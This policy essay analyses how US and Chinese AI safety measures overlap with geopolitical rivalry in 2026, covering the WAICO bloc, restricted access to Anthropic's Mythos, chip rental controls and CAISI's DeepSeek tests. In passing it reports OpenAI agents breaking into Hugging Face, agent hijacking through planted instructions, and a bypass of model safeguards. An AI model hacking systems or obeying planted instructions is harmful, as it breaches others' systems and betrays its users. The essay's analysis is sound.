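China has centred its AI diplomacy on access. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published in July 2025, calls AI an "international public good" and also acknowledges "unprecedented risks". Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that month, and 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

President Xi Jinping came close to Chang's argument in a speech the next day. He promised to help developing countries and prevent "new historical injustice in AI", and urged governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in the field, according to Renmin University of China (2026). *Waico*, an opinion article in Singapore's Business Times, read the remark about national security as an obvious rebuke to American policy.

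WAICO's 29 founders include Russia, Belarus and Serbia, although Chatham House describes them all as countries of the Global South. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members by early August, among them Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Vietnam. India, Nigeria, Rwanda and Singapore were not on the list, and no member of the G7 or the European Union had signed. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that WAICO had 38 founding members by November and that China was the first to ratify the agreement.

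WAICO's members have their own reasons for joining. At its first summit, Iranian foreign ministry official Mohammad Reza Ghaebi called for "fair, non-discriminatory, and affordable access" to models and computing power and warned that restrictions widen the gap between countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran is under American sanctions, so it would gain more than most countries from such access. Another Iranian official, Emadoddin Fatemizadeh, proposed a department for AI ethics, so the delegation treated access and safeguards as compatible.

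China has made few concrete promises so far. It has pledged 5,000 training places over five years. If these went only to the other 37 members and were split evenly, each would get about 27 a year.

Critics suspect that China's safety arguments serve its own interests, much as Chinese newspapers suspect Anthropic's. Xi wants AI to stay under human control, which Chatham House says in practice means control by Communist Party bodies. Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, thinks China will use WAICO to agree positions in advance and then promote them at the United Nations. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, sees a commercial strategy in which free Chinese models take market share and pricing power from American companies. She adds that models anyone can download earn their makers very little. Her comments appear in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future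 of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from the Slovak research institute CEIAS.

Xue Lan, a scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, rejects this suspicion. He told Eco-Business (*China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*) that China's concern about the digital divide is genuine and that it is far-fetched to see training as a way of imposing values. He may be right about the concern, but China also gains when foreign engineers learn on Chinese models, so its motives may be mixed, as some critics think Amodei's are.

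Indian commentators have been wary of both the United States and China. India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, argues that Washington attaches conditions to access, that Beijing offers access broadly while encouraging the use of Chinese standards, and that both are pursuing geopolitical aims. In *China’s new AI Club*, Bhadauria (2026), a retired Indian general, expects WAICO to deepen the divide between Chinese and Western rules.

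Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not endorsed China's plans for new institutions. Two months later, many of them joined one of those institutions. This is still consistent with his broader point that they want to deal with several powers at once, since a country can accept training from China without adopting its view of censorship.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. Both Anthropic and outside testers found the model unusually good at hacking. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

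| Organisations | Access in 2026 |
|---|---|
| About 50 initial partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase | From April |
| British banks | Promised in mid-April for the following week |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Not among the launch partners |
| Indian companies | None on the first list; a few unnamed organisations admitted in June |
| Indian government | Still negotiating in July |

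Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported the promise to British banks, and Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported the June admissions.

India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, compared the danger to "a threat of war" and told banks to protect their systems (Kumar 2026, *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*). India's software industry association, Nasscom, asked to join Glasswing. Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* reported that the government wanted "equitable" access for Indian companies, and that unnamed officials said it did not want to favour some of them over others. India would therefore have faced Anthropic's problem of deciding who gets access, on a smaller scale.

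These officials objected to India's place in the queue. In the remarks newspapers quoted, they did not accuse Anthropic of inventing the threat. Their requests suggest they believed in the model's abilities, though a government might also want such a tool for spying.

American officials gave two reasons for caution about sharing Anthropic's Mythos model with India, according to Techlusive's *India seeks access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI, but US hesitates to share* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The first was misuse, a safety concern, since every additional user is another chance for the model to reach an attacker. The second was that wider access might leave less computing power for the US government, which puts American needs ahead of Indian ones.

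In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners with such wide reach is a sensible use of scarce access, because repairing a flaw in widely used software protects people everywhere, but it also favours large countries. An attack on India's payment systems could easily affect 100 million people. Togo has fewer than 10 million people, so even the failure of every bank there would fall far short of that number.

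India did not wait for an answer. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that in July S. Krishnan, the top official in India's IT ministry, said models already available to the country could do 60 to 70 per cent of the testing. If he was right, the limits hampered Indian defenders but left them able to do most of the testing.

The harshest reading from abroad came from China, where Li Yan's *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026) called the limited release "an exclusive AI club" meant to preserve America's lead. Li works at a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, and uses the release to argue for Chinese self-reliance. The charge of monopoly is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's expectation that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

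The Chinese government may soon have to make a similar choice. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' models. If China blocked these downloads on security grounds, Li's description would apply to China too.

### Europe between two suppliers

Europe's experience suggests that rich countries can be shut out as well as poor ones. *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, a post on the blog of the software company SoftwareSeni, reports that ENISA was left out at the launch while Britain's AI Security Institute had trusted status. *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, an article in the Italian daily La Verità, argues that Europe should find a path independent of both powers,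 but concedes that it lacks the chips, infrastructure and models to do so.

Some Europeans see China's offer as the greater threat. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS that WAICO could make state control of information seem normal and compete with the EU's efforts to build human rights into AI rules. He called Serbia's decision to join a "wake-up call".

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, was less alarmed. She thought WAICO mostly gathered existing projects under one name, and that Washington's changing rules on foreign access to Anthropic's models could make China look like the steadier partner. Some Chinese models have weaker safeguards than Western ones, and she also argued that WAICO could make AI safer in every country that uses Chinese models if it led their developers to test them more rigorously.

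## When a safety measure serves rivalry

When a government restricts a rival's AI, it usually says it is protecting its people, and the rival usually accuses it of protecting its own companies. Both can be right. The same chips can run a hospital's software or a hacking campaign, so a rule that keeps them from an intelligence service may also hold back a whole industry.

### How a danger becomes an emergency

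In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the steps of securitisation. It begins when a speaker, usually someone in authority, declares a mortal danger to something that people think has a right to survive, such as a state or a nation. This declaration alone is only a "securitising move". If an audience accepts it, the speaker can take an exceptional measure that the ordinary rules of politics would not allow.

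| Step | Chen Yixin's essay, September 2026 | American rule on rented chips, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | China's minister of state security | The Commerce Department, directed by the Treasury and the National Security Council |
| Threatened object | China's political system and critical infrastructure | American national security |
| Audience | Readers of Chinese social media | Congress, industry and the public |
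| Exceptional measure | None reported | Licences that depend on who rents computing power abroad |

The American audience needed little persuading, since the House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January. Governments can also act without persuading an audience. Buzan and colleagues allow for threats so persistent that the response becomes routine. Export controls work this way, because the law already lets officials act without winning the argument again each time.

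Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, applies the theory to American policy in an interview in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). She says that the first Trump administration securitised technology competition by restricting particular companies, such as Huawei, and that the Biden administration turned those restrictions into a system. The Biden administration described this system as a "small yard" with a "high fence", but the range of restricted technologies kept growing. Cai also describes a minor securitising move that failed, in a dispute over a data centre in Utah, where accusers linked local opponents to China but later conceded that they had no evidence.

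Securitisation theory, by design, does not assess whether a threat is real. A minister who warns of a real epidemic goes through the same steps as one who warns of an invented one. Cai may be right that Washington has securitised AI, but that wouldn't show that its fears are false.

### Three governments' idea of safety

The threatened object also differs from one government to another. Guo and Zhang used securitisation theory to interpret their comparison of European, American and Chinese policy texts. They scored each pair of terms by how far the number of 15-term windows containing both exceeded chance:

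NPMI(x, y) = log[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and a score of 1 means they always appear together. For example, if "safety" and "health" each appear in 10 per cent of windows, chance predicts that they will appear together in 1 per cent. If they appear together in 4 per cent, the score is log 4 / log 25, or about 0.43.

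The researchers then drew a network of terms for each government. They treated the terms with the most connections as signs of what a government worries about, and terms connected to other influential terms as signs of how it acts.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | "High risk" | "Risk" | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Most influential terms | Conformity assessment, certifying bodies | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
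| What the government regulates, in the researchers' view | A product to certify before sale | A system whose risks each sector manages | A service that must not disturb social order |

Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability". Governments can sign a joint statement on AI safety and still have incompatible rules, because they call different things "AI safety" and regulate those. If so, cooperation can fail without anyone acting in bad faith.

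The American part of the comparison is weak, however. The paper's counts imply that "robustness", the term most closely associated with "safety" in the American texts, occurs in them only once. It appears in exactly 15 windows, which is how many a single occurrence produces when a 15-term window moves through a text one term at a time. The European link between "safety" and "health" rests on 83 uses of "health". None of the leading American terms refers to exports, chips or China, so the comparison covers how the United States regulates AI at home but not how it treats a rival.

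Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts record what governments intend, not what they enforce. They are less careful when they argue that governments regulating different objects cannot be competing over a single asset. The years-long dispute between Washington and Beijing over the same Nvidia chips is evidence against that claim.

### Four questions from trade law

Trade lawyers have long had to distinguish real safety rules from protection for domestic producers. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty of 1947 that still binds members of the World Trade Organization, lets a government restrict trade when this is necessary to protect human life or health. But the government may not use that permission as a "disguised restriction on international trade". The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, forbids product rules that restrict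 trade more than a legitimate aim requires. Together the two texts suggest four questions:

1. Is there a real risk?
2. Does the measure reduce it?
3. Does the government treat like cases alike?
4. Would something less restrictive do?

Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres shows how the questions apply. Brazil argued that discarded tyres collect water in which mosquitoes breed and spread dengue. In 2007 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted that the ban could protect health and that the proposed alternatives were not good enough. But Brazil had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc, whose old tyres breed just as many mosquitoes, so it lost on the third question without anyone having to show that it was lying about dengue.

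This section uses the four questions only as a yardstick and does not judge whether any AI measure is legal. Governments would probably defend their chip rules under Article XXI of GATT, a separate exception for national security that gives them much more freedom. An essay or a laboratory test does not restrict trade, although a government may use it to justify a restriction.

### Chip controls

The safety case for controlling chips is that anyone can copy software but few companies can make advanced chips, so a government that wants to limit dangerous AI can most easily start with the chips. Researchers call this compute governance. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that supporters of compute governance first worried about anyone misusing AI and then concentrated on China.

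Official statements support part of that account. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a security reason for its 2022 and 2023 rules, saying they restricted China's access to chips "critical for military advantage". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described the December 2024 rules as aimed at delaying China's advanced AI and "impairing its development of an indigenous semiconductor industry". Holding back an industry is a competitive aim, even if BIS pursued it because it saw that industry as a security risk.

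The rules of 16 November 2026 mainly restrict the rental of advanced American chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced ones, but in the mid-2020s they could apparently rent time on them in other countries, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent companies are in China or certain other countries. The threshold is the computing power of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Exports to those four Asian countries and Brazil also need licences, except when the customer is American-owned. The rules took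 effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

BIS (2026) defended the rules in modest terms when it announced them. It said that they stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing restrictions, and that it still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. The rule itself, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), refers to foreign actors who might use American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

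A hostile government with strong hacking tools is a real risk. On 20 November, after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was a technological lead for American developers (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In his argument, the lead is itself the safety measure, so its safety purpose can't be separated from its competitive effect.

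The rule should reduce the risk somewhat by closing a large legal route to advanced chips. The Cairo Review essay objected to an earlier version of this policy, arguing that no Chinese company with military links would trust sensitive data to a foreign data centre. That is probably true, but a civilian company could train a powerful model in Malaysia and take it home, where the army could use it. A better objection is that years of controls have left the best Chinese models only about half a year behind. Cai makes a similar point about Kimi K3, though she adds that American pressure raises Chinese developers' costs in the short term and will not automatically make them stronger.

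The rule is reasonably consistent as a military measure but inconsistent as protection against runaway AI. Chinese and American customers are different cases if the danger is a hostile army, so it makes sense to base the rule on where a company has its headquarters. But if the danger is that people lose control of AI, a customer's precautions matter much more than its nationality. The exception for American-owned customers would let OpenAI rent any number of chips in Singapore, even though its agents broke into Hugging Face.

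BIS could have chosen a narrower rule. Amodei expected the most powerful models to need more than one million chips, over 3,000 times the rule's threshold of 330, so the rule covers many Chinese customers who could not train such a model. A low threshold has some justification, since a company could otherwise split its work among several data centres, and a few hundred chips are enough to run a hacking model that somebody else has trained. BIS will also judge applications "on a case-by-case basis" rather than refuse them all, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Its decisions will help show how far security explains the rule. If BIS refused a Chinese hospital group that posed no evident military risk, for example, security would explain very little of that decision.

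The same rule removed a formal control from the last days of the Biden administration on exporting model weights, while tightening the rules on the chips that run powerful models. BIS had already said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation containing that control, and in June 2026 it restricted a model by other means.

Chinese officials said little about whether any of the risks were real. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that Washington had "generalized the concept of national security" and interfered in trade between China and other countries, according to the Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, gave their criticism some support by defending the rule on both security and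 competitive grounds. He said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would keep chips "out of ill-intentioned hands" and "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

Domestic politics may explain the timing better than either aim. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy over Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman. The New York Times reported that American authorities believe Chinese intelligence recruited her, but China rejects the report. In the Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University also blamed political pressure and "departmental power struggles".

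WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives this view some support. It points to a split within the government over whether to issue the rule, and says BIS had previously told companies that providing computing power was not an export and had asked Congress for a new law to cover it. But the House passed its bill ten months before Huang resigned, so the scandal can explain only the timing of the administration's action.

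### The June suspension

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5.

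Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The order fits securitisation theory awkwardly because the government took an exceptional measure without first trying to persuade the public.

Bypassing the safeguards of a model that is good at hacking poses a real risk, but the size of that risk is harder to judge. *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the bypass "narrow" and saying that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. The company had an obvious interest in saying so shortly before selling shares. If Anthropic was right, the order did little to stop attackers, who could use another model.

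The order does worst on the third question. It excluded a British bank that was trying to repair its software, along with engineers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the fault, but not American criminals, who could have used the bypass as easily as foreign ones. A government worried about Chinese or Russian spies could have named those countries, as the chip rules do. The order gave allies no exemption, which helps explain why Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thought China might look like the steadier partner.

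Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a less restrictive remedy, a new filter that it said blocked the reported behaviour in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to a newsletter, The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 Access After Trump Administration Drops AI Controls*. An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt would still have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, but the government accepted the remedy. The filter was not ready on 12 June, so a short suspension while Anthropic built it would have been defensible. But officials could have suspended the faulty model for all users and told Anthropic why.

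Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". He had earlier written that he was satisfied with the safeguards for a smaller group of trusted users.

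Chinese commentators interpreted the episode in different ways. The China Daily article *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the order to Cold War tactics. In the Fudan centre's analysis, Yao Xu and Guo Borui noted that the order had harmed Anthropic, the company that most wanted tighter controls on China. They argued that a company that ties itself to national strategy may suffer when the state extends its powers.

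Yao and Guo's interpretation fits the facts better. A plan to hold back China would be unlikely to start by cutting off a leading American developer's paying customers, and investors warned at the time that the freeze gave Chinese companies a chance to catch up. The order had a safety reason, and its competitive effect favoured Anthropic's rivals, both Chinese and American. Its poor design looks more like a result of haste than of economic rivalry.

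### The DeepSeek tests and the distillation advisory

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Anthropic later quoted CAISI's finding that a DeepSeek model complied with malicious requests far more often than American models did. CAISI also tested AI agents for hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an agent from its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the planted instructions.

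These are real risks to anyone who uses the models, and other laboratories can repeat the tests because DeepSeek publishes its weights. CAISI also made the comparison fairer by including an open-weight American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, alongside closed ones.

The choice of tests was less even-handed. CAISI measured how often each model repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, but had no matching test for claims favoured by Washington. It also compared the models' cost and general ability, which matter to buyers but have little to do with danger. Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A sound safety test can therefore also serve as an advertisement, much as Anthropic's announcement of Mythos did.

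A test doesn't restrict anyone, so the fourth question applies only to what a government does after the test. In October 2026 the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI products and services. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), China's commerce ministry replied that the order was "overstretching the concept of national security" and that Chinese developers offer safe, reliable services and obey local laws.

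An agency has good reason to avoid a service that sends its data to China. It could keep its data from going there by running an open Chinese model on its own servers, though the model would still be easy to hijack. The 2025 tests covered one Chinese developer, but the order covers all of them. A rule barring any model that failed a hijacking test, whether Chinese or American, would address the hijacking risk more precisely and give Chinese developers a reason to improve.

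The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued the September 2026 advisory that accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation. The safety concern is that a copy may acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. A copy that can help with hacking and refuses fewer requests would be more dangerous than the original. But a Chinese developer that copied Claude perfectly, safeguards included, would still take customers from Anthropic. Much of the harm is therefore commercial, and the agencies were protecting American companies' property as well as the public.

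China's commerce ministry accused Washington of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", The Korea Times reported. The ministry also replied that distillation is common, which is true but does not answer the charge, because developers commonly distil their own models, or other people's with permission, and the agencies were complaining about extraction without permission. To be consistent, the agencies would also have to warn about an American startup that extracted a model's capabilities without permission.

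The advisory does well on the fourth question because it warns developers and leaves them to protect their own systems. Sanctions restrict much more. By 20 October Washington had sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets, which may or may not have involved distillation. The ministry called the sanctions a "malicious act".

### Nvidia's chips and Chen Yixin's essay

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged back doors (hidden means of access) in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The US government banned the chip's sale to China in April 2025, then reversed the ban in July, about two weeks before the summons.

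In its defence, the regulator said, correctly, that American politicians wanted advanced chips to carry tracking technology. The Chip Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would have required a way to verify the chips' location, and Amodei was still supporting a bill of that name in November 2026. A government that depends on foreign chips has reason to ask what else they might do, but reporting a chip's location is different from letting an outsider control it or read its data. The regulator published no evidence that the H20 could do any of these things, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors.

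Demanding an explanation is a mild measure, and a sensible first step if the regulator really did not know whether the chip had a hidden function. The demand would reduce the risk only if Nvidia's documents, or an independent examination of the chip, could reveal such a function. The regulator made no similar public demand of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. It could justify the difference by saying that Congress cannot order Huawei to install a tracker. American officials use similar reasoning when they treat a Chinese customer differently from an American one.

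Every Chinese company that distrusts Nvidia's chips is a possible customer for Huawei, and Beijing wants China to make its own chips. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's newer H200 chips "as they try to build out their own chip stack". An American critic could therefore call the summons a pretext for protecting Huawei. That inference would have the same weakness as the one the Global Times made about Amodei, since a regulator can want to help Huawei and also fear American surveillance.

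Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on social media on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's appeared. He wrote that the hacking abilities of foreign AI posed "serious risks to my country's critical information infrastructure". He also warned that foreign spy agencies were using AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. The danger to infrastructure is well supported, since Anthropic made much the same claim about its own model's abilities and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

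Chen also warned about "ideological security," but a foreign model that tells Chinese users about censored events may threaten the party's authority without putting anyone in physical danger. Someone who accepted his point about power grids would have no reason to accept censorship as part of the remedy. Chen's accusation that "certain nations" use their lead in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere is a complaint about competition.

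Chen has an institutional interest too, since a security ministry gains money and authority when leaders fear foreign spies. The FBI and the National Security Agency have the same interest when they warn about Chinese developers. The technical claims in both governments' warnings are easier to check than the motives behind them.

The most direct response to the danger Chen described would be to find and fix the flaws in China's software before attackers found them. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos for this kind of work, but Anthropic does not serve companies under majority Chinese ownership. The restriction may keep a hacking tool from Chen's ministry, but it also denies Chinese banks and hospitals a way to defend themselves.

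## What suspicion does to cooperation between countries

Washington and Beijing each accuse the other of using safety to get ahead in AI, yet in 2026 they announced joint steps on AI after three presidential meetings. Whether suspicion prevents cooperation depends largely on what a country would lose if it cooperated and its rival did not.

### Restraint as an assurance game

In an assurance game, both players do best if they cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst. Suppose China and the United States each choose between limiting frontier AI development and racing. The payoffs below are illustrative.

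| A country's choice | If the other restrains itself | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3 | 0 |
| Racing | 2 | 1 |

A country that races alone gains a lead but runs a greater risk of disaster than if both had shown restraint, so it gets 2 rather than 3. Let p be the probability one country assigns to the other restraining itself. Restraint is then worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. The country should restrain itself only if 3p is greater than p + 1, so p must be above 0.5.

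Suspicion lowers p, the probability a country assigns to its rival holding back. A Chinese official who thinks American calls to slow AI development are a plan to contain China will expect American developers to continue in secret. If the official puts p at 0.3, restraint is worth 0.9 and racing is worth 1.3. China then races, even if its leaders accept the danger and would have preferred both countries to stop. A rival that slows down only because it fears lawsuits is as useful a partner as one that fears extinction, since the payoffs depend on whether it slows down and not on its reasons.

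Cooperation that costs little to try is much less sensitive to distrust. Suppose the two governments set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. If China reports its incidents and America keeps quiet about its own, China has embarrassed itself and given away some information, but its developers have lost no ground. Write s for the payoff from being let down in this way. The country should cooperate if 3p + s(1 − p) is greater than p + 1, which gives

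p > (1 − s) / (2 − s)

If s is 0.9 instead of 0, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. A government should then join even if it sees only a one-in-ten chance that its rival will keep its word. The model therefore predicts that narrow cooperation will survive distrust that rules out limits on development.

The prediction about limits assumes that racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. If it were worth 4, racing would be worth 3p + 1, always more than the 3p from restraint, and no amount of trust would help. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Li Yan, the Chinese researcher who called the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview an exclusive club, thinks AI is a typical case. She writes that the louder the calls to brake, the faster everyone moves, because each side fears losing the initiative in computing, military AI and industrial standards. But countries refuse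 to pause alone in both games. The games differ in whether a country would keep racing if it knew that the other had stopped. A government would stop too if it expected superintelligence to escape everyone's control, but not if it expected superintelligence to win wars.

### From Geneva to Washington

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. Tarun Chhabra, who jointly led the American delegation, later testified to the Senate for Anthropic. The governments issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

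That is hard to explain with the model, since few kinds of cooperation require less than talking. The talks may have had a drawback that the model leaves out. If taking part looks like a concession, suspicion can end even cooperation that requires little. Beijing may have worried that routine meetings about risk would suggest it could tolerate the chip controls, or it may have held back because Washington wanted the meetings more.

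The two presidents did agree in November 2024 on something narrower, that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, describes that statement as a forerunner of the 2026 announcements. The agreement fits the model well because a country that keeps people in charge of its own missiles loses little if its rival secretly does otherwise, and would probably want people in charge anyway.

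After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The leaders kept AI separate from trade bargaining. A new trade board would deal with "non-sensitive goods" and leave chips and AI "outside the room", according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

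Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. It began 11 days after Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing, which both governments had criticised. On the last night of the visit, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. China published its own account the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match almost word for word apart from the name of the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both sides had agreed to use that name. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military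 crisis communications.

The agreement shows less about suspicion than its timing suggests. The dispute concerned an American company's proposal that Trump himself had denounced, so Beijing could distrust Amodei and still deal with the president. Trump may even have been an easier partner because he had called the danger a hoax and nobody could plausibly accuse him of exaggerating it to contain China. A better test is the American security agencies' charge of malicious distillation that same month. Beijing rejected the charge, and the agreement went ahead anyway.

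Trump and Xi did not obviously share a view of the danger. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* contrasted Trump's repeated dismissals of the threat with Xi's insistence on human control. In Xinhua's account of their talks on 24 September, however, Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more closely on it. This is a Chinese summary, and Chinese officials had reason to make him sound agreeable. But two governments that disagree about the risk of extinction might still want an incident channel, just to avoid mistaking a runaway program for an attack.

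Neither published text defined an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asking whether the term covered a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would sit at each end. A narrow definition might exclude the next accident, while a broad one would make it easy for each government to decide that it had nothing to report.

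### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release and how people keep control of them. He also warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

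Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad, and three days after that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China threatened countermeasures that week, but it neither cancelled the talks nor dropped AI from them, which suggests that suspicion does not make all cooperation impossible. Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug. China called the discussions "positive and constructive" and said both sides had promised to cooperate more on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

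The two governments gave quite different accounts of what they had agreed. Bessent announced on American television on 20 November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump the countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account named no specific limits on military systems.

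Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). Taiwan's UDN reported in *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* that he also told Fox News the two countries would work together on sensible safety rules.

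| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange "by November 2026" | "AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel, September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, November | Humans involved in any major military operation | AI to remain under human control |
| Where the November account appeared | Interviews with Bessent and Trump | Official statements |

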